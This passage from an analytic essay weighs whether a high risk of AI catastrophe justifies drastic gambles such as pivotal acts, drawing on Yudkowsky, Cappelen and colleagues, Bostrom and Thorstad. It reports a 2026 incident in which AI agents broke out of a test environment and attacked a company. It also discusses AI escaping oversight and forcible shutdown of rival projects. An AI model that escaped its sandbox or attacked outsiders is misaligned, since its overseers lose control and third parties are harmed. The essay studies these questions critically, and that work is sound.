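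These estimates count against premise 1 as a claim about informed opinion. At a baseline risk of 10%, a gamble has to offer better than 90% survival to beat caution. In the threshold model, doubling the spread while lowering the mean by half a unit improves the chance of survival only when the baseline risk is above roughly 70%, and even among the summit's attendees only nine of 59 gave a figure that high. Someone who gives 20% has strong reason to work hard and make sacrifices for caution, but no reason from this argument to gamble. Only a minority, who think the others are badly wrong, give estimates high enough to support gambling, so the case for it depends on how well supported those estimates are.

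### How an estimate comes out too high or too low

Cappelen and colleagues approach the question from the side of survival. They describe four ways in which humanity might get through, and treat them as layers of protection, any one of which is enough:

- a technical plateau, in which scientific obstacles keep AI from becoming extremely powerful;
- a cultural plateau, in which humanity bans the research;
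- alignment, in which powerful AI has goals that keep it from destroying humanity;
- oversight, in which people can reliably detect and disable systems that would.

"Destruction" here covers extinction, near-extinction and a loss of people's power to make meaningful choices. It happens only if all four layers fail, so its probability is the chance that the first fails, times the chance that the second fails given that the first has, and so on. The percentages below are each layer's chance of succeeding if the ones before it have failed.

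| Imagined forecaster | Technical plateau | Ban | Alignment | Oversight | Destruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Believer in alignment | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Believer in a ban | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

Moderate disagreements about the layers produce very large disagreements about the total risk. Cappelen and colleagues write that the optimist rates humanity's survival 6,561 times as likely as the pessimist does, but in fact the pessimist rates destruction 6,561 times as likely as the optimist does. Their survival estimates, 99.99% and 34%, differ only by a factor of about three. The smaller ratio is the relevant one for someone weighing a gamble, because the gamble has to beat the pessimist's 34% chance of survival.

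None of the five estimates reaches 90%. To reach that figure with four equal layers, a forecaster must give each layer only a 2.6% chance of preventing catastrophe, or 1.3% to reach 95%. The four layers are very different. One depends on the limits of computer science and another on the behaviour of governments, and few people know enough about both to put each below 3%.

A pessimist can reply that the layers don't fail independently, and that people who fill in such a table forget this. Suppose the world is equally likely to be easy, with each layer working 70% of the time, or hard, with each working 5% of the time. Before any layer has been tested, each has a 37.5% chance of working, and multiplying four failures at that rate gives a 15% chance of destruction. The correct figure is 41%, because the first layer's failure is evidence that the world is hard, which makes the other layers more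 likely to fail too. *AI Survival Stories* allows for this by making each layer's chance conditional on the earlier failures, but it is easy to forget to lower the later numbers when filling in the table.

An estimate can also come out too low if someone breaks the route to catastrophe into many steps and multiplies their probabilities. Joseph Carlsmith's 2022 report on power-seeking AI estimated the risk at about 5% by 2070 from six premises, each of which he thought at least 40% likely. He later raised the figure to more than 10%. Yudkowsky calls the general error the multiple-stage fallacy. In 2015, for example, the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination. An even chance at each gave Trump about a 2% chance overall, and he won. People rarely raise the probability of a later step enough to account for all the earlier ones having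 happened, so adding steps drives the estimate towards zero whatever the subject.

Multiplying the probabilities of many steps can mislead in the other direction too. A pessimist who lists what must go right (researchers solve alignment, the leading company uses the solution, rivals copy it, nobody steals the system) will find survival unlikely just because the list is long. Much of the disagreement between the two sides is about whether survival requires every step to go right or could happen in several separate ways, and multiplying can't settle that.

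High estimates also leave out ways of surviving that nobody has thought of. Cappelen and colleagues mention that a fifth layer for "other survival stories" could be added to their four, but leave that to the reader. If the fifth layer has a one-in-ten chance of working when the others have failed, the pessimist's estimate drops from 65.6% to 59%. If the chance is one in three, the estimate drops to about 44%. People who have spent years studying how an AI could escape control have had less practice imagining unexpected ways to survive.

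Nuño Sempere, a professional forecaster, made a related argument in a 2023 essay on why estimates of catastrophe such as 80% by 2070 made him uneasy. He wrote that a small, clever community had put great effort into finding arguments for catastrophe, and no comparable community had done the same for arguments against it. Someone who reads everything available will therefore find more good arguments on one side, even if that side is wrong. He also distrusted long chains of reasoning built on vague concepts, because small errors at each step can add up. Sempere still thought the risk was important, but believed something had gone wrong when people treated doom as nearly certain. Several confident Cold War forecasts of nuclear war failed, which gives his view some support.

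Yudkowsky replies to this sort of doubt that errors don't usually help. An engineer who is fundamentally wrong about rocketry, he wrote in 2022, should expect the rocket to explode sooner and in some way nobody foresaw, not to reach its target on half the fuel. If survival requires hitting a small target, more uncertainty makes a miss more likely. This is a good reply about alignment, but it applies less well to the plateaus. Scientific surprises could easily leave AI weaker than expected without anyone aiming for that. Governments can also act better or worse than expected.

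Events in 2026 bear on two of the layers, oversight and a ban. In July, OpenAI agents broke out of an isolated test environment and attacked the software company Hugging Face. According to SMARTmania, about 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and some 700 joined the attack. That makes today's oversight look poor, although the agents were trying to beat a test rather than seize power, and OpenAI did find out. In September, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei called for a slower pace of development, and OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed. Irving told Reuters that this was too little and that the companies could stop on their own. A reasonable person might have lowered the figure for oversight, raised the one for a ban, and ended up with much the same total.

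### Waiting before gambling

Someone unsure of the baseline risk has a reason to find out more before acting on it. The strength of that reason depends on what makes up the uncertainty.

Suppose someone is 75% confident in a grim view, on which humanity has a 5% chance of surviving the present course, and 25% confident in a hopeful view, on which the chance is 60%. Their overall chance of survival is 0.75 × 5% + 0.25 × 60%, or 18.75%. If they must choose today between the present course and a gamble that offers a 20% chance whichever view is right, they should gamble, though this raises the chance of survival by only 1.25 percentage points.

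Now suppose they will learn within a year or two which view is correct, and can then gamble if it is the grim one or carry on as normal if it is the hopeful one. Their chance of survival is 0.75 × 20% + 0.25 × 60%, or 30%. That is ten percentage points higher than if they gamble today, and the whole gain comes from the hopeful case, where gambling would have cut their chance from 60% to 20%.

The gamble may disappear while the person waits, though, leaving them with the default 18.75%. If the chance of this is L, waiting gives (1 − L) × 30% + L × 18.75%, which is better than the gamble's current 20% unless L is above about 89%. The gamble could also survive but get worse. In this example, waiting would still be slightly better if the gamble's chance of success fell from 20% to 7% during the wait.

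New information is never this reliable in practice. If it points to the right view only 80% of the time, waiting gives 25.75% and is worthwhile unless the chance of losing the option exceeds 82%. At 60% reliability, waiting gives 21.5% and the limit falls to 55%.

Confidence matters more than reliability. Someone who is 95% sure of the grim view has a baseline survival chance of 7.75%. Gambling now raises it to 20%, and learning first raises it to 22%, so a 14% chance of losing the option to gamble while waiting is enough to justify acting at once. Someone with a single firm survival estimate of 18.75% gains nothing from waiting. Two people can therefore agree exactly on the baseline risk and rightly disagree about whether to gamble now. The argument for gambling now requires both a high estimate of the risk and near-certainty about that estimate, and the previous pages give several reasons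 why few people are justified in being that certain.

A pessimist may reply that with only one critical try, the lesson would come too late. This objection is serious if the lesson is about alignment. It is weaker if the lesson is about governments, because it becomes clearer each year whether states will regulate AI companies or agree on a ban. Much of the disagreement among pessimists is about what governments will do.

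Bostrom also has a model in which testing resolves some of the technical uncertainty. Its decision-maker starts out unsure whether a finished system carries a 1% risk, a 99% risk or one of five levels in between. Each time safety work cuts the risk by a fifth, a test returns "fail" with a probability equal to the remaining risk. Under the best policy, the decision-maker launches quickly after repeated passes and holds back after repeated failures, which does better on average than any launch date fixed in advance. The tests barely distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one, but they identify the very risky systems.

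Bostrom adds that testing is useful only if the people in charge let the results change their decision. Yudkowsky thinks they won't. In his 2022 essay, he imagined researchers warning that a system may be planning to deceive its makers, and managers carrying on because the warning isn't certain and rivals are close behind. If he is right, the companies will learn little by waiting. An outsider considering a drastic scheme could still benefit from waiting, because they only need to be able to change their own mind.

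### Schemes that look better than they are

So far the gamble's 20% has been taken as given, but a plan chosen because it looked best of many tends to turn out worse than estimated, an effect called the optimiser's curse. James Smith and Robert Winkler showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006) that this happens even if every estimate is unbiased, because the option with the highest estimate is likely to be one whose errors were favourable.

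Suppose ten schemes each have a 12% chance of working, and a planner's estimates of those chances are typically off by 5 percentage points. The scheme that looks best will, on average, seem to have about a 20% chance. That would make it look slightly better than the default in the waiting example, when its true 12% chance makes it much worse. With only three schemes, the best-looking one would seem to have about a 16% chance, so considering more schemes increases the overestimate.

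Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine an estimate with what one would have expected of such a plan beforehand. If schemes of this sort typically have an 8% chance of success, and a planner's errors are about as large as the real differences between schemes, an estimate of 20% should shrink halfway toward 8%, to 14%. For plans with no track record, the errors are probably larger and the estimate should shrink more. The estimate for the cautious course is less inflated, because nobody chose that course for its high estimate. The problem is worse when several planners choose separately, which is the *unilateralist's curse* discussed in "Acting without others' agreement".

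Yudkowsky argued less formally and reached a harsher conclusion. His essay proposed that people should help humanity "die with dignity". The rival slogan was "playing to your outs". He measured dignity in the log odds of survival, so any real improvement counted, however poor the odds remained. In the essay, an imagined reader has a clever scheme and admits there are arguments that the scheme is almost certainly misguided. The reader asks why not act as though it will work, since everyone is dead anyway if those arguments are right.

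He gave several reasons why not. He said that someone who plans on a false assumption has stopped living in the real world, and so will miss any real chance that turns up. He thought that surviving worlds would mostly be ones where people kept doing sound work to improve their poor prospects and were in a position to use unexpected luck.

Yudkowsky also argued that people don't stop at one convenient assumption. If there were a good argument for betting everything on something improbable, he wrote, a person would get to do it only once, but in practice they assume away the next unpleasant fact too. A planner who makes five assumptions that are each 40% likely is preparing for a world with a 1% chance of being real, and Yudkowsky suspected that most such people don't keep count.

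He discounted the schemes themselves very heavily. In a field this unforgiving, he thought, a plan that looked certain to work even to him might really have a 50% chance, and one that looked 40% likely to work had no chance. He didn't derive these numbers, and they may be too severe, but Smith and Winkler's result would also suggest adjusting the estimates downward.

Last, he said that such schemes usually do active harm, because their inventors dismiss objections with "we're all doomed otherwise" and because the schemes draw resources from steadier work. The four layers in *AI Survival Stories* show one way this could happen. Suppose a drastic plan to improve oversight would alarm governments so much that no ban could follow. For the forecaster who gives a ban a 30% chance and oversight a 10% chance, oversight would then have to become 37% likely to succeed just to make up for the lost ban.

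One commenter on the essay insisted that people should adopt even a plan that broke ethical rules if it raised the odds of avoiding catastrophe by one in a hundred thousand. Another replied that most people who think they have found such a gain are wrong about its size, and often about whether it is a gain. The reply seems right, since no one can estimate a change that small well enough to tell whether it helps or hurts.

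Another reason a very high baseline risk need not favour gambling is that the beliefs behind it (that alignment is extremely hard and that plans in this field go wrong) also lower the chance that a gamble works. The waiting example assumed a 20% chance of success under either view. Suppose instead that the gamble has a 10% chance if the grim view is right and a 50% chance if the hopeful one is. The overall chance is still 20%, but most of it now comes from the hopeful cases, in which carrying on as normal would have done better. In the grim cases, which were supposed to justify the gamble, it raises the chance of survival from 5% to 10%.

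## Outcomes worse than the default, and successes that do not last

The calculations so far have relied on premise 2, the claim that nothing much worse than the default catastrophe can happen.

### A third outcome

Suppose survival is worth 1 and catastrophe 0, so a cautious course with a 10% chance of survival has an expected value of 0.10. Suppose also that a gamble gives a 20% chance of survival, a 70% chance of the same catastrophe and a 10% chance of something worse, worth −1.5. Its expected value is 0.20 − 0.15 = 0.05, half that of the cautious course, even though it doubles the chance of survival.

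The gamble breaks even when the worse outcome has a value of −1, as far below catastrophe as survival is above it, because the gamble adds ten percentage points to the chance of both survival and the worse outcome. If it added only one point to the chance of the worse outcome, that outcome would have to be ten times as far below catastrophe to cancel the gain. Only the added risk matters, so if the default course carries the same 10% risk of the worse outcome, that risk does not affect the comparison. A gamble that reduced the risk would have a further advantage.

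The risk-averse person from the earlier examples, who squares probabilities, turns the gamble down sooner as the worst outcome gets worse. If that outcome lies x below catastrophe, this person values the gamble at −x + 0.81x + 0.04, where 0.81 is the square of the 90% chance of avoiding the worst outcome and 0.04 is the square of the 20% chance of survival. The same person values caution at 0.01, so the gamble loses its advantage once x reaches about 0.16.

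A third outcome, worse than the default catastrophe, also removes the limit that a high baseline risk put on a gamble's losses, because the gamble can now make things worse even in worlds that caution would not have saved.

### What could be worse

The most obvious candidate for an outcome worse than the default is vast and lasting suffering. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne mention in *AI Safety* (*Philosophical Studies*, 2025) that an AI might enslave and torture people forever instead of killing them, so the damage may have no maximum.

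Permanent tyranny counts as a catastrophe here, but a mild dictatorship would be better than extinction, and a sufficiently cruel one would be worse. Scoring all three outcomes 0 hides these differences.

The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh has raised a related possibility, that people survive alongside AI but have permanently poor lives. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, replying to critics of *AI Survival Stories*, doubt that this is likely. If humans and AIs coexist peacefully, or humans control the AIs, they find it hard to see why people would live badly for long. If AIs control humans and want their resources, whatever leads the AIs to push people down to subsistence would also lead them to push people below it, and humans would die out. This reply is reasonable for AI that is indifferent to people, but weaker for human control, because it treats humans as one party. A gamble that leaves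 a few people in charge of a very powerful AI could be bad for everyone else for a very long time.

A great war is another outcome that could be worse than the default. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne point out that the United States and China could fight a nuclear war over an AI race even if neither built powerful AI. A gamble that provoked such a war could leave the survivors still facing the danger from AI, with weaker institutions for dealing with it.

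The last of these outcomes is the same catastrophe happening sooner. Suppose caution carries a 90% chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone in ten years, while a gamble taken today has an 80% chance of killing everyone at once. Let S be the number of years a person can expect to live if humanity survives. Leaving aside deaths from other causes, that person can expect 0.1S + 9 years under caution and 0.2S under the gamble, so the gamble is better only if S is above 90. With an ordinary 40 years left, a person can expect 13 years under caution and 8 under the gamble. With the 1,400 years in Bostrom's model, the figures are 149 and 280.

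### Whether extinction swamps everything else

A defender of the gamble can reply that extinction is so bad that these considerations don't change the calculation much. The philosopher Derek Parfit held that a war that kills everybody would be many times worse than one that kills 99% of humanity, because it would also prevent all the lives that might have followed. On this view, ten lost years or a terrible war shortly before the end would matter little compared with losing a future that might last millions of years.

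I think this answers the worries about war and timing for anyone who expects a long future after survival, but it doesn't answer the worry about lasting suffering. The length and size of the future make extinction a great loss, and they make a miserable future just as great an evil. If a century of misery is as bad as a good century is good, and both futures last equally long, the miserable one is worth exactly −1.

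The defender then has to argue that the gamble adds little to the chance of a miserable future. An AI that doesn't care about people has little reason to keep them alive in misery, so perhaps the gamble adds only a tenth of a percentage point. In that case, the miserable future would have to be a hundred times as bad as survival is good to cancel a ten-point gain in the chance of survival. Such a small increase seems plausible for a gamble that fails outright, but less plausible for one that half succeeds and produces an AI that keeps people alive on the wrong terms.

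### When delay makes the failure larger

Failures also differ in scale, and *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?* uses this to argue against safety measures themselves. In its analogy, a rock climber who is certain to fall asks an onlooker for chalk when she is four feet up. The chalk would help her climb higher but would not prevent the fall. Without it she breaks a few bones, but with it she falls from high enough to die.

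Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne then replace the climber with AI and the chalk with safety measures. They assume that AI will at some point fail, which they define as directly causing at least 10,000 deaths. They also assume that a failure will probably be worse the more powerful the AI is, and that safety measures delay the first failure until the AI is more powerful. If people should not do what they expect to make things worse, then they should not provide the safety measures. They present this as a puzzle because the reasoning seems sound but the conclusion is very implausible.

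The argument applies to gambles whose success does not last. A raid that set every AI laboratory back ten years would make the eventual failure worse if the laboratories later failed anyway, with better chips and stronger systems. The paper acknowledges in a footnote that if damage has a maximum, the argument works only below it, just as a climber's fall stops getting worse once it is high enough to kill her. The argument therefore gives people a reason to fear delay if they think a failure today would be survivable, but not if they think it would already mean extinction and that nothing is worse.

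The strength of the argument depends heavily on how certain failure is. If an early failure would be half as bad as a late one, a measure that postpones failure is worth taking when it has a better than 50% chance of preventing failure altogether. If the early failure would be only a hundredth as bad, the measure needs a better than 99% chance.

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne think safety will not get that good, because it depends on fallible people and devices and requires precision, which damage does not. In another footnote they consider someone who thinks a tiny chance of avoiding catastrophe is worth taking, which is close to the gambler's position. They compare taking that chance to throwing a dart at a board whose bullseye keeps shrinking while the area around it fills with hazards. They are denying premise 2, since if all misses were equally bad, there would be no downside to throwing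 the dart.

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, accept that every safety technique depends on fallible parts, but point out that several techniques together can be much safer than any one of them. If ten techniques each fail a tenth of the time, independently, all ten fail together once in ten billion. If they always fail in the same circumstances, the chance is still one in ten. After comparing seven alignment techniques, Dung and Mai tentatively conclude that the techniques share many weaknesses, but not all. The shared weaknesses are a reason for concern about overall safety, but they are far from making failure certain.

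I think a more damaging objection is that an early failure may not prevent the later one. The paper gives the case of a terrorist who plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, a town of 30,000 and a city of 400,000, when only the village can be saved. If the village is saved, the first successful attack is larger, but if it isn't, total deaths rise from 430,000 to 432,000. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne accept that saving the village is better if the later attacks are certain to happen. They reply that in the AI case the later disasters are not certain, and that an early disaster might lead people to prevent them, as the destruction of the village might lead people to protect the town.

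The argument therefore works only if early failures change what people do. *Warning shots for AI existential risk*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, examines pandemics caused by AI, military uses and attacks on infrastructure, and concludes that quite possibly no such event will bring about an adequate response. *Will there be warning shots?*, on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, adds that AI companies usually respond to bad behaviour by retraining the system until the behaviour is rare, without finding out what went wrong. If these doubts are right, leaving AI unsafe would add an early disaster without preventing the later one. A forum reader also objected that the paper overlooks a halt, the main measure many pessimists want. If AI development stopped early enough, safety measures would not be needed.

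### Gambling with other people's losses

People who gamble for resurrection, such as managers of failing firms, have little left to lose, but everyone else may have a great deal to lose.

Suppose a bank owes its depositors $100 million and has assets worth $90 million. If it closes today, the owners get nothing and the depositors lose $10 million. The managers can instead put everything into a venture with a 20% chance of turning the assets into $130 million and an 80% chance of leaving $50 million. On average the venture loses $24 million. But the owners gain an average of $6 million, since they keep $30 million if it works and lose nothing if it fails. The depositors, or whoever insures them, lose an average of $30 million more than if the bank had closed.

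Political leaders can be in the same position. Downs and Rocke (1994), in *Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection*, modelled heads of state who know more than their citizens about how a foreign intervention is likely to go. Citizens who cannot check a leader's judgement have to go by results, which can push some leaders into risky choices.

Goemans and Fey (2008), in *Risky but Rational*, showed that leaders may gamble even when everybody has the same information. In their model a leader wants only to stay in office, which requires the support of more than half of the people who choose leaders. If each of n such people supports the leader with probability s, the leader's chance of survival is roughly

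Φ(√n (s − 1/2))

The threshold formula also applies here, with half the votes as the threshold. With 200 voters and 40% expected support, the leader has about an 8% chance of keeping office. A military gamble that moves support to either 20% or 60%, with equal odds, raises that chance to 46%. In the model, support rises in proportion to the outcome of the war, so the country gains nothing on average from the gamble.

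Their example is Germany's decision in January 1917 to let its submarines sink ships without restriction, although its leaders expected this to bring the United States into the war. The German elite had refused political reform and believed that only a profitable peace would prevent a revolution. The chancellor, Bethmann Hollweg, called the plan an all-or-nothing gamble. When he asked what would happen if the admirals were mistaken, they asked him what position he expected to be in by autumn without the submarines. Karl Helfferich, who ran the interior ministry, had warned that the plan could make a serious situation worse. Congress declared war on Germany in April.

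Even a moderate defeat would have ended the careers of the German leaders who made the decision, so a total defeat seemed little worse to them. Other Germans had much more to lose from a total defeat. Goemans and Fey present the case as an illustration of their model, not a general test of it, and they concede that leaders who lose totally may suffer a worse fate than losing office.

This fits a trailing AI company only in part. Its shareholders can lose no more than they invested, and finishing fourth may be worth little, so they could gain from a rushed release that has a small chance of winning the market and a larger chance of harming strangers. The company could not pay for a disaster costing more than it is worth. Fear of losing status may add to the temptation. In *Losing Face and Sinking Costs*, an experiment with senior political and military leaders, this fear made people more likely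 to keep putting money into a losing investment, although having power reduced the effect. The task was a game for money, so it is weak evidence about AI executives.

But unlike the owners of a failed bank, the owners of a trailing AI company usually still have more to lose, because its staff and computers are valuable and a rival may buy them. More importantly, executives would die in an extinction like everyone else, so their losses are not capped in that case, though they are still far smaller than society's. An executive who would accept a 1% risk of death for a place in history is making a choice that mountaineers also make. If the same 1% risk applies to eight billion people, the expected toll is 80 million deaths.

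A company about to lose its investors may therefore have nothing to lose, while the people its product might harm still have something to lose. Someone who says "we have nothing to lose" may sincerely believe that humanity is doomed and also have a personal incentive to believe it, and outsiders will have trouble telling how much each contributes to the claim.

### What a failed gamble takes with it

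A failed gamble may return the world to the default path with a lower chance of survival, rather than cause a catastrophe immediately.

Suppose humanity has a 10% chance of avoiding catastrophe, and a plan has a 5% chance of removing the danger. If a failed attempt leaves the original chance unchanged, the plan raises the total to 5% + 0.95 × 10%, or 14.5%. But if failure halves that chance, the total is 9.75%, slightly worse than not trying. A low baseline chance therefore does not by itself justify the gamble, because the plan's chance of success may be even lower.

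A failed gamble could make the outcome worse than the default. After a failed attempt at sabotage, rivals would hide their computing centres and refuse the inspections that any treaty would probably need. If a company known for caution tried to take control and failed, voters might stop listening to everyone who had shared its concerns, including people who had opposed the attempt. These cases illustrate Yudkowsky's complaint that drastic schemes do active harm.

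A failed gamble would be a poor warning, because a disaster caused by people who wanted stricter rules would do little to win support for those rules. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne suggest using accidents to build support for a ban, but they distinguish this from causing accidents, which they say raises further ethical problems.

*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that some of this damage has begun without any dramatic gamble. Early risk analyses of nuclear systems established levels of risk that society accepted. But AI companies and safety organisations, the paper says, have used talk of an arms race and of extinction to push their own risk tolerances, and so have removed a decision about human life from democratic deliberation. The criticism is fair where a company cites the danger as a reason to build faster. It applies less well to MIRI, which also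 talks about extinction but wants governments to stop the work.

### How much survival is worth

A gamble that succeeds against one danger may not protect against the next. If three similar dangers arrive one after another, and the chance of surviving each is 10% with caution and 20% with a gamble, the chance of surviving all three is 0.1% with caution and 0.8% with gambling. Gambling is still better, but its advantage is less than one percentage point, compared with ten for a single danger.

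In *High risk, low reward* (2023), the philosopher David Thorstad generalized this kind of reasoning using a model from the philosopher Toby Ord, in which each century of human life has the same value v and the same risk r of extinction. The expected value of the future is v(1 − r)/r, which is four centuries' worth at a risk of 20% a century and nearly a thousand at 0.1%. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f is worth fv, whatever the risk is, so even removing it entirely is worth no more than one century. In this model, a high risk therefore doesn't make prevention more valuable, contrary to the usual assumption, and if each later century is better than the last, it makes prevention less valuable.

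The same model can be used to value a gamble that raises the chance of surviving this century by ten percentage points. Surviving is worth v/r, where r is the risk in each later century.

| Risk in each later century | Worth of surviving this one | Worth of ten extra points |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.1 centuries | 0.11 centuries |
| 20% | 5 centuries | 0.5 centuries |
| 1% | 100 centuries | 10 centuries |
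| 0.1% | 1,000 centuries | 100 centuries |

This weakens the reply that extinction outweighs everything else, because that reply assumes the last rows of the table are correct. If later centuries are as dangerous as in the second row, a gamble that deprived people of half a century of ordinary life, through war or an earlier catastrophe, would have no net benefit.

The usual answer is that the danger will pass. Carl Sagan called the present the "time of perils", a stretch of high risk that ends if humanity gets through it. Thorstad gives the value of cutting this century's risk by a fraction f, if the perilous period lasts N centuries and a safe future after it is worth V, as

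fv[1 − (1 − r)^N] + f r (1 − r)^(N−1) V

The second term contains nearly all the value, and it shrinks fast as N grows. If the risk is 20% per century during the period and 0.1% per century afterwards, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 16 centuries if the period lasts two centuries, 2.8 if it lasts ten and 0.1 if it lasts fifty. Thorstad compares someone who has a 20% chance of dying on each day of one weekend with someone who faces the same odds every day for a year. Protecting the first person is well worth the effort, but the second will almost certainly die anyway.

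He examines three reasons to expect the period of high risk to be short (growing wisdom, richer societies spending more on safety, and settlement of other planets) and finds none of them strong enough. But he sets aside the reason that matters most here, that advanced AI might end the danger by managing every other risk. A reader of Harris's summary of the paper objected that this is the main reason people believe in a time of perils. Another reader replied that the idea of an AI that fixes everything forever is "severely unproven", but eventually agreed that it deserved more than a footnote.

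Uncertainty about long-run risk strengthens the case for the gamble. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, argues that this risk may be much lower than his models assume. It quotes the philosopher Nick Beckstead's view that we would not be justified in being very confident either way about whether humanity will last a billion years. Someone who gives a 90% chance to a 20% risk in each later century, and a 10% chance to a 0.1% risk, should value survival at 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 1,000, or about 104 centuries. Thorstad's result is strongest for people who are nearly certain that the risk will stay high.

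Destroying rivals' chips, a common example of a pivotal act, would not erase the knowledge of how to make more, so the danger would return within years unless something else changed. To end the danger permanently, some government, alliance or AI would have to be able to stop everyone else indefinitely. That power would also make permanent tyranny possible, so anyone who defends a gamble by promising lasting success will struggle to argue that failure could be no worse than the default.

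## Pivotal acts

Destroying rival projects' chips is the standard example of a *pivotal act*, and few people in this debate have seriously defended anything more drastic. Supporters apply premise 3 to the first group that builds powerful AI, arguing that stopping every other project offers better odds than leaving them alone, even if the attempt is very risky.

### What the term covers

The entry *Pivotal act* on Arbital, a reference website that Yudkowsky helped to found, defines the term as an action that will make a large positive difference a billion years later. It labels this definition "guarded", meaning that people should resist stretching it.

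The worry is special pleading. Suppose a funder who fears extinction offers grants for AI safety, and a researcher applies with a paper on how driverless lorries will affect truckers' jobs. Lost jobs could slow the economy, which could make countries more hostile and an AI arms race harder to avoid. Each link is possible, but truckers' unemployment is one small influence among a great many, and the paper would not change the danger.

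Arbital also explains the idea with a pack of cards. Most of the cards are harmless, but a few are aces, which stand for superintelligences. A red ace is a good outcome, a black ace is a disaster, and the dealer keeps dealing until an ace turns up. A card that raised the share of red aces from 10% to 90% would be pivotal. A card that slowed the dealing by 1% would not be, and neither would one that raised the chance of a red ace from 50% to 51%, though that would be very welcome. A joker that kept every ace out of play forever would settle the game, but not necessarily well, since it would rule out the red aces too.

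"Pivotal" originally covered both good and bad events, so a superintelligence wiping out humanity would have counted. Researchers lacked a word for the good events alone, and by late 2021 they used the term only for those that secure a win or make one drastically more likely.

The term also spread at about that time, and its meaning loosened. According to *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific*, a 2022 forum post, most people picked it up from context around the time MIRI published a series of conversations in 2021, and some used it for anything that delays AGI by a few years or decades. A delay alone, such as one caused by a raid on computing centres, doesn't meet the strict definition. One reader pointed out that a delay can meet it if somebody has a second plan ready and the delay is long enough to carry it out.

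A pivotal act need not involve force. One of Arbital's examples is a limited AI that makes computer copies of fifty researchers' brains and runs them at 10,000 times normal speed. The copies could do a century's thinking in under four days. They would still have to solve alignment, but they would no longer be racing against everyone else. Most of the dispute is about acts that forcibly shut down other projects.

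### Why Yudkowsky thinks one is necessary

Yudkowsky made the case in 2022, in a long list of reasons to expect AI to kill everyone. He started from a time limit, guessing that two years after the leading project gains the ability to destroy the world, five other actors will have it too, and that weaker ones will follow as chips spread and methods improve. If the strongest projects agreed to hold back, they would only delay this, unless hardware and software progress both stopped worldwide.

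The first group to build a safe system therefore also has to use it to stop everyone else from building a dangerous one. A group can make its AI safe by keeping it weak, but Yudkowsky remarked that a sponge is also very safe, and a sponge would not stop a careless company from destroying the world six months later.

He then argued that no weak system could do this. If a modest effort were enough to stop every dangerous project, people could do it today without AI, but they can't, because the other projects don't want to stop and are about equally capable. The group therefore needs a system that can do things its makers cannot, and such a system is not safe by default. Yudkowsky compared it to a nuclear reactor core, which stays safe only while its design keeps working. The makers could not limit it to one job, because methods that solve one hard problem carry over to others, just as a program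 that can drive red cars can also drive blue ones. They also could not practise, since a group that tried to shut down its rivals and failed would not get a thousand more attempts.

His example of a pivotal act was to "burn all GPUs", the processors on which companies train AI. He said he did not advocate this. He meant it as a slight overestimate of how powerful a system the first group would need, and thought a real plan should be easier to carry out safely. He also believed that every pivotal act he knew of was outside what people consider acceptable to propose, so he used an openly extreme example to discuss the difficulty without recommending a policy. He tested alignment ideas against it by asking whether a given method would work on a system that powerful.

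Yudkowsky also said he would accept a system that could perform a pivotal task with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. A system with a 49% chance of killing all eight billion would meet that standard. Its expected toll is 3.9 billion deaths, which is much better than the baseline for someone who puts the risk of extinction without it at 90% (7.2 billion) and much worse for someone who puts that risk at 10% (800 million). Yudkowsky did not expect to face many choices near that threshold. He asserted, without arguing for it, that nearly all the difficulty lay in getting from certain death to anything less, and that a group that managed this could probably reduce the risk below 5% with slightly more effort.

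A reader of Critch's first essay questioned its starting point, which Critch accepts, and asked why a safe first AGI couldn't protect people without stopping other projects, by developing vaccines, deterring attackers and helping rivals reach agreements. The reader later conceded that the careful project might spend so much on safety that less cautious ones overtook it. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), who work on governance at MIRI, gave another reason to doubt that such protection would be enough. They expect AI to produce at least one weapon, perhaps a biological one, that is cheap to use and too hard to defend against. They add that even where defence eventually wins, attackers may be ahead for a time.

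The claim that no weak act exists is easier to doubt. It depends on the projects being roughly equal, which is true of companies but not of a company and its government. A government can close a laboratory without superhuman AI. Yudkowsky's reasoning therefore shows at most that one company cannot stop the others safely. He makes an exception for a worldwide halt in hardware and software progress, which governments might impose, though in 2022 he saw no sign that they would.

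### How much an act could add

Suppose the first group to build powerful AI has a 10% chance of aligning it, and that in half of the worlds where it succeeds, another project later builds an unaligned system and everyone dies. Humanity's chance of survival is then 5%. If the group plans a pivotal act that works 80% of the time when alignment holds, and a failed attempt is fatal, the chance of survival rises to 8%.

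But the act needs a more powerful system, and the group needs it before its rivals catch up. If the haste cuts the chance of successful alignment from 10% to 6%, survival falls to 4.8%, and the gain is gone. The act improves on the default only if alignment still succeeds more than 6.25% of the time. (If a failed attempt leaves the ordinary even chance of survival intact, the act gives 9% without haste and 5.4% with it, so a small advantage remains.)

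Even a perfect act could not raise the chance of survival above 10% in this example, because the act requires an aligned system. Here too, the belief that makes the baseline risk high limits what the gamble can achieve. For someone who thinks the first group has an 80% chance of aligning its system, the same act raises survival from 40% to 64%, a gain of 24 percentage points instead of three. Pivotal acts therefore add most for people who think that alignment is fairly easy and rivals are reckless, a combination of views Yudkowsky does not hold.

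The example also treats the 90% of cases in which alignment fails as lost whatever the group does, which makes the gamble seem to risk little. But a patient group might discover the fault in its system and decide not to use the system, whereas a group committed to acting before its rivals has a reason to overlook the fault.

### What planning one does to a company

Critch's first essay is mostly about the years before a pivotal act. He imagines a company that intends to shut down all other AGI projects by force, and he counts hacking and other attacks on property that injure nobody as force.

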